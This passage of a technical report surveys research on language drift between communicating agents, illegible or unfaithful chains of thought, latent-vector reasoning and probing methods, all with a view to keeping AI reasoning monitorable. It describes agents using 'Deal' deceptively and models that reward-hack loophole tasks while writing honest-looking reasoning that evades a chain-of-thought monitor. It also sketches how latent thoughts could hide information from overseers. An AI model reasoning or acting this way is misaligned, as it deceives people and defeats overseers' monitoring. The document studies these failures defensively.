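When both agents adapted during this practice, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore let only one agent learn and kept its partner, a model that imitated people, fixed. After every four updates to increase the learning agent's reward, they gave it one update on human conversations. Its perplexity on human messages, which measures how poorly a model predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

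Some phrases still acquired a new use. Agents that were trained with rewards and also planned ahead often said "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human conversations, people seldom kept negotiating after one of them said this. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to expect this and used the phrase to get their offer accepted. Although the term was coined later, this looks like pragmatic drift, because "Deal" was still good English but no longer meant that the agent agreed.

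In July 2017, news stories claimed that alarmed researchers had shut the project down because the agents had invented their own language. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that the researchers had neither panicked nor shut the project down. The team wanted agents that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which English had broken down and changed the training to reward correct English. The exchanges quoted in the press included lines such as "I can can I I everything else", an example of structural drift, which is the easiest form to notice.

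### Translating through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift more exactly. One agent translated French captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already trained on translated talks. During joint training, the second agent learned to produce the correct German. The first earned more reward the more probable its English made that German, but no reward for the English itself.

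The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three rows of the table show results with protections added to the reward. One is a fluency score from a language model trained on captions, and the other measures how well the English matches the picture.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
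| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both agents, with picture matching | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both agents, with fluency | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both agents, with fluency and picture matching | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by about 15. One English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The message never mentioned a man, but the German translation correctly did. Another pair of agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in their training data linked the two words.

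Both protections raised the German score as well as the English one, so the agents did better at the task with protected English than with the drifted code. Agents may drift from human language during reward training simply because nothing keeps them using it, even when drifting does not help with the task.

### What a penalty on unusual words can prevent

A common remedy is to penalise an agent for moving away from a fixed model of human language. If $\pi_\theta$ gives the agent's probabilities for its messages and $\pi_0$ gives the fixed model's, training maximises

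$$\mathbb{E}[R(m)] - \beta \sum_m \pi_\theta(m)\log_2\frac{\pi_\theta(m)}{\pi_0(m)},$$

where $R(m)$ is the reward for message $m$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured here in bits.

Suppose the fixed model gives "child" a probability of 1 in 4 at some point in a sentence and "punk" a probability of 1 in 4,096. An agent that always writes "child" there receives a penalty of 2 bits, and one that always writes "punk" receives a penalty of 12 bits. The penalty therefore discourages both broken grammar and strange word choices.

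It is much weaker against private conventions, because it can penalize a complete private code no more than a harmless habit. Suppose that two captions are true of both scenes and that the fixed model gives them equal probability. The agents could use one caption when the target is the darker scene and the other when it is the lighter one. The receiver needs only 1 bit to choose between two scenes, so this code would fully identify the target. The sender's penalty would be 1 bit per message, the same as if it always wrote the same caption regardless of the target.

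In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, the penalty preserved most of the grammar, but reward training still made the messages less useful to people. The average log-probability of a message under a model of English was about −9 for a sender trained only on captions, −442 after reward training without the penalty, and −12 after reward training with it. People picked the right scene 78 percent of the time using the caption-trained sender's messages, 62 percent after reward training without the penalty, and 69 percent with it.

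Lee and colleagues' fluency score has a similar weakness. Used alone, it made messages slightly more probable as English than when it was combined with picture matching, but the messages were less accurate. An overseer who tracked only how natural the text looked would have preferred these less accurate messages. Word swaps like the "punk" one also occurred with the fluency score, though less often.

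### Grounding, relearning and fixed partners

Picture matching, or visual grounding, protects meaning directly. A separate network, trained on pictures and their captions, scores how well each English message fits the picture it should describe. An agent that writes "punk" for "child" loses reward because the word does not fit. Lee and colleagues found no such swaps when they combined grounding with the fluency score. But grounding requires an independent record of what the message is about, and it does not prevent pragmatic drift, since "Mike has a hat" fits the picture.

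Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, needed no such record. They repeated a cycle that starts with an agent called the student:

1. Copy the student. The copy is the teacher.
2. Train the teacher for reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages, and start again.

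As with Ren and colleagues' new learners, brief imitation filters out odd exceptions, but here the first student already knows English.

In the French–English–German game, reward training alone raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. With relearning, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score held steady. The English messages also became more fluent. A network that matched them to pictures did as well as before, so their meaning had apparently neither improved nor worsened, although rare words still drifted.

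The cycle protected the agents' English only while it continued. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept rising.

Relearning probably does little to prevent pragmatic drift. If the teacher consistently uses one true caption for darker pictures, the student can learn that habit as easily as any other regular pattern. Lu and colleagues could not have detected this, because they measured fluency, fit with the picture and overlap with human translations, and a private convention can leave all three unchanged.

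Another method is to mix training on human examples into the reward training, as Lewis and colleagues did. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, enough training on human examples stopped the drift, but the setting that preserved English best scored 3.6 points lower on German than relearning did. The group's later paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that mixed training can collapse in its late stages and that relearning makes a model worse at predicting human text. It combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

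In Lazaridou and colleagues' most successful method, a language model with fixed weights produced 20 candidate captions, and reward training affected only how the sender chose among them. People given the chosen captions picked the right scene 86 percent of the time. Training only the choice of caption rules out new grammar, but private conventions can still develop, as they did in the experiment with human-written captions.

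Using a receiver that cannot adapt removes one source of such conventions, because the sender can no longer rely on a partner that is learning its habits. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the learning receiver with a fixed one, human success with the penalised sender rose from 69 to 75 percent. In latent reasoning, the same weights produce and read each latent thought, so the receiver cannot be held fixed while the sender learns.

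### Drift in written reasoning

A written chain of thought is also text that a model uses to earn a reward, so it could drift in the same ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the clearest case, in which a model trained to reason using only rewards, without worked examples, often mixed languages within one chain. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. Because this reward doesn't depend on what the words mean, it protects only against language mixing.

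Other chains stay in one language and still make little sense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models and found that several reasoning models wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave readable answers. The problem was worse on harder questions. Accuracy fell by about half when a model had to rely on only the legible parts of its chain, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But among many chains sampled for the same question, the legible ones did no better or worse than the others, so it is unclear whether illegibility itself helps.

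*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reward training on problems with checkable answers can make written reasoning easier to monitor, and links the gain to a narrower, more predictable style of reasoning. The gain was negligible when the training problems were excessively hard, and allowing longer chains of reasoning could reduce it. These limits make the result less reassuring, because hard problems and long chains are typical of the most capable models.

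Models could also communicate more accurately in short messages by leaving ordinary language. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a game in which one described a picture and the other picked it out of ten candidates. When they told GPT-4o to invent a concise language for describing flags, its partner picked the right flag 89 percent of the time from descriptions of about 10 characters, compared with 79 percent for ordinary language of the same length. A partner that did not know about the special language did about 10 to 15 percentage points worse with flags and 30 to 40 points worse with pictures of simple geometric shapes.

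These games show that a model that already knows English can come up with a more efficient code when messages have to be very short, though they are not examples of drift because no training took place. Developers who reward short chains of thought to save computing time may therefore add pressure towards such codes.

### Readable chains that leave out the reasoning

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied chains of thought that stay readable but stop describing what the model does. They trained small language models on three tasks, each with a loophole. In the programming task, code earned the full reward if it passed two visible tests, even if it solved nothing else. In the mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement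 into the formal language Lean, but a meaningless statement also earned the reward if its syntax was valid.

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the models learned to write what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an output that exploited the loophole. They did this even when the reward did not depend on the chain of thought. When the researchers also rewarded chains of thought that a monitor classified as innocent, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks.

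They proposed an extra reward for chains that are informative about the output. For each question $x$, the model writes 16 chains $z_1,\dots,z_{16}$, each with its own output $o_i$. The reward rises with

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i,x) - \log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i \mid z_k,x),$$

which compares how probable an output is after its own chain with how probable it is on average after all 16. If one chain announces that it will exploit the loophole and ends in −1, that output is far more probable after this chain than after the honest ones, and the value is high. If every chain looks honest and the model answers −1 regardless, the chain makes no difference and the value is zero.

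An AI judge then scored the chains from 0 to 4 on coverage and legibility. Coverage is how completely a chain explains the output, and legibility is how easily a person can follow the chain.

| Reward | Programming: coverage / legibility | Mathematics: coverage / legibility | Lean: coverage / legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 / 4.00 | 2.13 / 3.97 | 0.98 / 4.00 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 / 4.00 | 3.27 / 3.95 | 0.97 / 4.00 |
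| Task, monitor and informative chains | 2.60 / 3.99 | 3.33 / 3.95 | 2.47 / 4.00 |

Legibility was almost perfect throughout, even where the chains left out most of what mattered. Coverage is a better guide, but it can still mislead. On the mathematics task, it rose from 2.13 to 3.27 when the model trained against the monitor, even though the monitor caught less. The reward for informative chains kept the monitor accurate on the programming and mathematics tasks and largely prevented exploitation of the loophole. On the Lean task, the reward only reduced exploitation.

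Text that looks fine but misleads a human reader resembles pragmatic drift. But in Lazaridou and colleagues' game, the sentence about the hat had a private meaning, whereas these chains may have carried hardly any information about the output. The new reward addresses this lack of information, but it cannot rule out private meanings, because a chain that determines the output through a secret code would earn just as much.

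To look for ways a model might game their reward, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it in the prompt how the reward worked. It copied its answer into the chain more often, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1 percent of cases. Since they also found little sign of private codes, the words in these models' chains probably kept their ordinary meanings, which latent thoughts lack from the start.

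### A penalty for vectors

The KL penalty compares two sets of word probabilities. A latent thought in Coconut or CODI is a single vector that the model computes without choosing among alternatives, so there are no probabilities to compare. There are also no human-written vectors from which to build the fixed model $\pi_0$.

Developers could create probabilities by adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the vector. If $h$ is the current model's vector and $h_0$ is the vector that an earlier, frozen copy would produce at the same point, the KL divergence in natural units becomes

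$$\frac{\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is a penalty on the squared distance between the two. This would slow the vectors' movement, but it ties them to an earlier model rather than to human language. It helps an overseer only if the earlier model's vectors were readable.

Developers could also use the model's output matrix to convert the latent thought into word probabilities, then apply the usual penalty to those. But the next reasoning step still takes the whole vector as input, and the penalty depends mainly on the most likely words. Doubling a word's probability from one in a million to two in a million adds only about two millionths of a bit to the penalty. A model could leave the likely words' scores alone and store information in small changes to the scores for thousands of unlikely ones.

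Anwar and colleagues' reward would be easier to transfer to models that reason in vectors, since it needs only the probability of an output given the reasoning. It would encourage latent thoughts that affect the answer, but these can still be unreadable because vectors lack the ordinary word meanings that help people understand written reasoning.

### Tying latent thoughts to written steps

Without a penalty on words, developers have to connect the vectors to text another way. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, but neither requires the replaced steps to be recoverable from the vectors.

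Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, made this a training goal. Their method, Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), trains one model to reason in latent thoughts and to write out what they contain. The model first reads a question $x$ and produces latent thoughts $z$. It then uses them twice, once to give the answer $a$ and once, after a separate instruction, to write the human reasoning $c$. Training minimises

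$$-\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid x,z)\;-\;\frac{1}{|c|}\log p(c\mid z),$$

where $|a|$ and $|c|$ are the lengths of the two texts. The question $x$ is missing from the second term. When the model writes out its reasoning, it sees only the latent thoughts, so it cannot make up an explanation by solving the problem again. In one variant, each latent thought has to yield one particular written step.

The extra goal did not make the models less accurate. In a simple version for a language model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8k arithmetic problems was 35.0 percent with the text goal and 34.0 percent without it. In a model that also handles images, average accuracy over six tests was 63.7 percent with the goal and 61.5 percent without it. The best SELR language model reached 42.5 percent on GSM8k, compared with 30.8 percent for Coconut and 64.1 percent for a written chain of thought.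 However, the written chain took more than 150 tokens, while SELR took six latent thoughts.

Recovering the text worked less well. The image model used three latent thoughts, one each for a summary of the task, a description of the picture and the reasoning. The decoded reasoning, which an overseer would most want to read, was the least similar to the human version by four of five measures. Its BLEU score was about 11, compared with about 20 for the summary.

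Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well the decoded text agreed with the model's final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best version averaged 0.53 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones. They take this difference as a sign that the text reflects the model's reasoning. But the difference could also arise because training teaches the model to write the human solution, which leads to the right answer. A decoder that always produced something like a correct solution would agree with right answers more than with wrong ones. A faithful account of a mistake should lead to the mistaken answer, and the low score for wrong answers suggests that the decoded text often doesn't.

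The text goal also allows the vectors to carry content that the decoded text doesn't show. It requires that the written steps can be recovered from the vectors, but not that the answer depends on those steps. The decoder could recover the steps from one part of a latent thought while another part determined the answer. This would be the counterpart of pragmatic drift, because the decoded text would be fluent and true but leave out what the next step uses.

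Structural drift would be harder to notice in vectors than in text. A human reader who sees "table table table" can tell that something has changed, but a decoder trained on human text tends to write fluent sentences whatever it receives. If the vectors changed meaning after the decoder had finished training, the overseer would probably see a plausible but wrong explanation rather than nonsense.

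### Whether the connection survives more reward training

SELR learns from written solutions, and its main experiments do not continue with training for reward alone, so they do not show whether the latent thoughts would stay readable under such training. The closest evidence comes from agents that exchange words. Lu and colleagues' agents began to drift as soon as relearning stopped, while protections that stayed in the reward throughout training, such as Lee and colleagues' picture matching, kept working. If latent thoughts behave the same way, a connection to text that developers establish only at the beginning will wear off, so the text goal has to remain part of the training.

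That may be difficult. The text goal needs a written solution for every problem, but developers use reward training largely because it needs only a way to check the answer. They could mix in older problems that have written solutions, as Lewis and colleagues mixed in human conversations, but the model might then keep its latent thoughts readable only on those problems and not on new ones.

If reward training also adjusts the decoder that reads the vectors, the decoder and the reasoning can adapt to each other, as a sender and a learning receiver do. A frozen decoder avoids this but can become less accurate as the vectors change. An overseer could use both kinds of decoder and treat growing disagreement between them as a warning.

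A direct test would train several copies of a SELR model further for correct answers, some with the text goal and some without. At intervals, a person or a separate model would read the decoded text and predict the answer the reasoning model was about to give, right or wrong. This applies Lazaridou and colleagues' comparison of human and trained receivers to vectors. If the outside reader's predictions get worse while the reasoning model's accuracy rises, the vectors are drifting away from the text. If that happens even in the copies that keep the text goal, and the written steps are still easy to recover, the model has developed private conventions that the text goal did not prevent.

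## Probing: what a message refers to and whether it is used

A decoder that turns latent thoughts into sentences can write fluent text even when a different part of the vector determines the answer. To check a narrower claim, such as that a vector contains the number 30, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from a message or an internal vector. A successful probe shows that an outsider can recover the property, but not that the vector stands for that property or that later computation uses it. Some of the clearest examples of this gap come from communicating agents.

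### How researchers train and test a probe

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model's second latent thought contains the time for the crosswords in problems like Carmen's. The overseer runs the model on 5,000 such problems, saves the second latent thought $h$ from each, and labels it 1 if the crosswords take more than half an hour and 0 if they don't. The simplest probe is linear and turns a weighted sum of the vector's numbers into a probability:

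$$p(\text{label}=1 \mid h) = \text{logistic}(w\cdot h + b).$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on 4,000 of the problems and does not change the model. The overseer then tests the probe on the other 1,000.

A score of 88 percent means little without a comparison, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual ones. If most of the crosswords are short, a probe that always gives the more common label might already score 80 percent. Researchers also train the same probe on vectors from a network with random weights, because even random features retain a good deal of information about the input. For an upper limit, they can train a separate model to predict the label directly from the text.

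A probe may also memorise its training data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a flexible probe might score 95 percent on the real task and 90 on the control, while a linear probe scores 88 and 55. The linear probe is less accurate but gives much better evidence, because its selectivity is 33 points rather than 5. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something spurious.

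Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones. But linear probes miss properties that a vector encodes non-linearly, such as colour in the code where it depended on whether two symbols matched. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A very flexible probe has the opposite problem, since it can recover anything that could be worked out from the input.

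This problem is serious for latent reasoning because everything in a latent thought follows from the prompt and the model's weights. A powerful enough probe could solve Carmen's problem itself, using whatever the vector retained of the question. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore includes a comparison with what can be reconstructed from the input in its definition of finding a representation. The overseer should check how well an equally simple probe does with vectors from the question alone. If that probe does as well as the one applied to the latent thought, the latent thought has not made the crossword time any easier to read.

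### Recovery, reference and use

A probe may recover a property from a message that refers to something else. Suppose that nearly all the circles in a collection are blue. A probe can then predict the colour from a message that means "circle", even if the sender never distinguished colours. To find out which property the message refers to, we need cases where one occurs without the other, such as red circles.

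A probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model does not use. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's vectors, and found that removing an easily recovered property did not always hurt the model's performance. But probes do sometimes find information that a model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's vectors, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement.

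### Agents that match each other but not the world

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, asked what the agents' symbols referred to in the game with photographs of 463 everyday things. An image-recognition network turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, which the sender and the receiver each converted into a vector of their own. Since the two pictures in a round always showed different things, Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents' vectors to preserve the similarities in the input, so that the vectors for two dogs would be closer together than those for a dog and a chair.

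They tested this with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience for comparing two systems that represent the same items. It measures how similar each pair of items is within each system, then correlates the two lists of similarities. For systems $r$ and $q$, the score is

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{sim}(r_i,r_j),\;\operatorname{sim}(q_i,q_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j,$$

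where corr is a correlation of ranks. The method never compares a vector from one system directly with a vector from the other, so the vectors can have different lengths. Here is an invented example with three pictures.

| Pair | Similarity in input | In sender | In receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog, second dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| First dog, chair | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Second dog, chair | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

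The sender and receiver rank the pairs in the same order, so their score with each other is 1. Both reverse the order in the input, so each has a score of −1 with the input. Both agents represent a dog as more similar to a chair than to another dog.

The real agents showed a similar but less extreme pattern. In the 96 of 100 runs in which they learned to communicate, the sender and receiver had an average score of 0.98 with each other and only 0.33 with the input. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. For pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

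The sender's vectors for pictures of the same kind of thing became less alike, with their average similarity falling from 1.94 to 0.57 on a standardised scale. If the agents had simply lost distinctions they didn't need, such as the difference between one dog and another, these vectors would have become more alike.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the agents pairs of random noise images instead of pictures. Agents trained on photographs picked the target 95 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Other agents had trained on a version of the game meant to encourage general concepts, in which the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two things. These agents scored 87 percent on noise. When the researchers swapped which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of cases. The symbols seem to describe how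 the target differs from the other image, perhaps something like "the one with more of this feature", rather than what the target is.

The noise test shows that the agents could succeed without concepts. It doesn't prove that they ignored concepts when they had photographs, and some of the original structure may remain at a score of 0.33. But someone who saw only their success with photographs of beavers and bayonets would have had good reason to think the agents had words for both.

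Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, looked for conditions that make messages refer to objects. They used a harder game in which the receiver had to pick the target out of 128 images. Messages carried the most information about objects when the agents used an image network already trained to recognise them. Agents whose image networks were trained from scratch could reach a similar level if the sender and receiver got differently cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of each picture. Low-level details then differed between the two versions, so the agents had to rely on features that both versions shared.

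These results are mixed evidence on whether pretraining will keep latent thoughts close to human concepts. Pretraining helped Mihai and Hare's agents, but Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents also received features from a pretrained network, and their own vectors lost much of the structure of those features during the game. By analogy, a language model's concepts may survive training to reason in vectors if the task continues to require them. Neither paper draws this analogy.

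### When any grouping of meanings will do

The noise result has a theoretical explanation. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \,\big|\, S(x_1)=S(x_2)\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2\big],$$

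where $S(x)$ is the message for input $x$. They proved that a discrimination game, in which the receiver picks the target from several candidates, can have a perfectly good solution that fails this test.

For example, suppose that the inputs are 1, 2, 9 and 10, all equally common, and that the sender has two messages. A sensible code uses one message for 1 and 2 and the other for 9 and 10. An odd code uses one message for 1 and 10 and the other for 2 and 9. With one randomly drawn distractor, the receiver has to guess only when the distractor has the same message as the target. That happens half the time with either code, so both earn the same reward. The reward depends on how often the sender uses each message, not on what the inputs that share a message have in common.

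In a reconstruction game, the receiver must produce the number itself and loses more the further off it is. With the sensible code, the receiver's best guesses are 1.5 and 9.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. With the odd code, the best guess is 5.5 for both messages, and the error is 16.25, the same as with no message at all. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that every optimal code for this game is semantically consistent, as long as a consistent code is possible and the receiver can learn any response to a message.

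In practice, discrimination did not produce completely arbitrary codes. The researchers trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and compared each code with a version that randomly reassigned the messages. Inputs that shared a message varied 48 percent less than in the random version after reconstruction training, and 18 percent less after discrimination training. Yet the discrimination agents, whose code was less meaningful, picked the target out of 41 candidates 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the reconstruction agents.

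Vectors are rarely identical, so the relevant test for latent thoughts is spatial meaningfulness. This stricter test requires inputs to be similar whenever their messages are close, not only when they are identical. Reconstruction guarantees this if the receiver performs well enough and its output changes only gradually as the message changes. Ben Zion and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether trained agents pass this test.

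A reward for correct final answers resembles the discrimination game, because it doesn't depend on how close a latent thought is to any particular meaning. Self-explainable latent reasoning, which makes the model write out the human solution from its latent thoughts, is closer to reconstruction. If the analogy holds, latent thoughts trained only on final answers could group problems in ways that make no sense to a person. This analogy is the report's own and is imperfect, because a latent thought in arithmetic has to help produce a number rather than pick one from a short list.

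### Detecting rules in messages automatically

Probes test one property at a time. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents a method that automates the search for a whole dictionary. ASRD groups messages by the value of an attribute, such as the shape in the picture, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. If several positions belong together, it records the combination. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in all groups, since those cannot distinguish one value from another.

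The researchers tried ASRD on agents that described pictures of two shapes, one placed beside, above or diagonally from the other. One set of senders used messages with ten positions, seven of which never changed. Of the other three, the first was always 12 when the picture showed two outlined circles, and the last two were always 10 when it showed two filled circles. ASRD found no pattern for the placement of the shapes. The receivers identified only 24 percent of the pictures correctly, perhaps partly because the messages left placement out.

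With photographs of people, animals and round objects, the agents were correct roughly 95 percent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. ASRD found rules, up to 25 for one sender, but for at least some senders each rule tied a whole combination of symbols to a single attribute value, such as skateboarding. Such rules are hard to extend to anything new. The method also needs a person to supply a list of attributes, and it examines only what senders do. Running it on randomly relabelled pictures, much as in a control task, would show how many rules appear by chance.

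### Messages with no effect

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that a message depends on what its sender sees or does. Positive listening means that the message changes what its receiver does. They also found agents that learned to signal even though no agent was listening.

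In their games, two agents chose actions at the same time, and a payoff table gave the reward for every combination. The researchers drew new payoffs at random each round and showed them to both agents. Before acting, the agents took turns sending each other one symbol. Their interests only partly overlapped, so each could benefit from knowing the other's plans.

Speaker consistency, a measure of positive signalling, is the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

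$$SC = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\log_2\frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}.$$

Take 100 rounds in which a sender uses two messages, x and y, and two actions, A and B.

| Message | Sender then plays A | Sender then plays B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 10 |
| y | 10 | 40 |

Each message and each action occurs half the time, so $p(m)\,p(a)$ is always 0.25. Speaker consistency is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits. An onlooker who guessed A after x and B after y would be right 80 percent of the time.

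Nothing in this table involves the receiver. To measure positive listening, Lowe and colleagues used the causal influence of communication (CIC). They held a game fixed, changed only the message, and recorded how the receiver's action probabilities changed. For one game,

$$CIC = \sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a\mid m)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)},$$

where $a$ is now the receiver's action. The final figure is an average over many games. With the sender from the table and one game in which x and y are equally likely, three different receivers would give these values.

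| Receiver | Plays A after x (%) | Plays A after y (%) | Causal influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Responds a little | 80 | 60 | 0.03 |
| Responds strongly | 90 | 10 | 0.53 |

Speaker consistency is 0.28 bits in all three cases. We also need to calculate causal influence within each game before averaging. Suppose the receiver's best reply to x is A and to y is B in half of the games, and the reverse in the other half. A receiver that always follows the message would play A half the time after either message. If we pooled the games, the messages would seem to have no effect, although they determined every action.

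Lowe and colleagues' agents appeared to communicate, but changing a message rarely changed the receiver's action. In the smallest games, with two actions and four messages, average speaker consistency was 0.20 in natural units, or about 0.29 bits, while random messages scored almost zero. Causal influence, as the researchers report it, has a minimum of 1.39 rather than zero when there are four messages. In 89 percent of the smallest games, it was within 2 percent of the minimum. In the largest games, that share was 99.9 percent.

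To find out where the signalling came from, the researchers changed how the agents trained. The table shows speaker consistency in natural units.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets a random message instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

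The signalling appeared even when no message ever reached the other agent, so it cannot have developed because it was useful. It almost disappeared when separate networks produced the messages and the actions. In the normal design, both came from the same last hidden layer. To choose well, the network has to separate, in that layer, situations where A is the better action from situations where B is. Any message computed from the same layer, even with untrained weights, is then likely to differ between the two kinds of situation.

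The agents could probably ignore the messages because the payoffs, which both agents could see, were enough to predict the opponent's action. Lowe and colleagues trained probes to make this prediction, and leaving out the opponent's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy.

Latent reasoning models share both features of this experiment. In Coconut, a latent thought is the last hidden state of the same network that produces the answer, so the two could be linked only because they share that network. Later steps can also attend to the prompt, just as the agents could see the payoffs. Lowe and colleagues' results suggest that a probe may find the answer in latent thoughts that the model doesn't need. They did not study latent reasoning models, but two studies from 2026 did.

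### Two studies of latent thoughts

Both studies intervened on the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI but reached different conclusions. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang and colleagues describe latent thoughts as compressed, faithful encodings of reasoning steps. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues argue that we should treat them as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

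| | Chang and colleagues | Aswal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 to 8 billion parameters | Mainly GPT-2 |
| Tasks | Arithmetic, general knowledge | Arithmetic, logic puzzles |
| Models without latent reasoning, for comparison | None | Pause tokens, written reasoning, plain GPT-2 |
| Interventions | Removing, editing and transplanting thoughts | Removing thoughts, restoring them after corruption, changing selected directions |

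Chang and colleagues first matched groups of latent thoughts with steps in a written chain. Using a method related to representational similarity analysis, they compared the similarities among the latent thoughts with those among the written steps and found that the two patterns were strongly aligned. They then tested whether a linear map could turn each latent thought into the hidden state at the end of the matching written step. The map raised the average similarity between the two by 0.61. When the researchers converted latent thoughts directly into word probabilities, the top word was right 38 percent of the time.

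These tests measure recovery and don't settle what a latent thought refers to. A latent thought and the matching written step come from the same problem, so both may contain the problem's numbers and topic. A map could use that shared content to match them even if the latent thought contained nothing about the reasoning step. A useful control would be to match each latent thought with a different step of the same problem. If the map did almost as well, it would mostly be recovering information about the problem.

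Aswal and colleagues built their study around controls. One model went through Coconut's training stages with pause tokens in place of latent thoughts. These tokens are the same for every problem, so nothing passes from the network's last layer back to its first. Another model kept the latent thoughts but mixed up the training stages. The researchers then looked for two patterns that earlier work had taken as signs of reasoning.

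The first was parallel search in logic puzzles. As Coconut produced more latent thoughts, it gave more probability to points on the correct path and less to the alternatives, as if it were exploring several paths and narrowing them down. The pause-token model showed the same pattern. The model with mixed-up stages showed the reverse, even though it still fed its vectors back. The pattern seems to come from the training stages rather than the latent thoughts.

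The second was a scratchpad in arithmetic, in which latent thoughts convert into the intermediate results of the written solution. Overall, the pause-token model produced more of these results than CODI, although it solved 26 percent of the problems and CODI solved 42 percent. A GPT-2 trained to reason in writing also showed part of the pattern. Plain GPT-2 showed almost none of it, so the pattern requires some training for the task, but not training to reason in vectors.

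The intermediate results can still be meaningful despite these controls. A pause-token model can also calculate 30 at one position and look it up from a later one. If it does, a probe that finds 30 at the first position is correct. But the controls show that the pattern isn't evidence for a mechanism that only latent thoughts provide. They also show that more readable intermediate results don't necessarily mean better reasoning.

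### Removing, editing and restoring thoughts

Chang and colleagues found that removing all six latent thoughts changed 10.7 percent of answers, while keeping only the first changed 8.7 percent. They conclude that early thoughts are "causal hubs", but these figures are weak evidence that the first thought has a special role. If all six contributed equally, keeping one would reduce the share of changed answers by about 1.8 points, close to the 2.0-point reduction they found.

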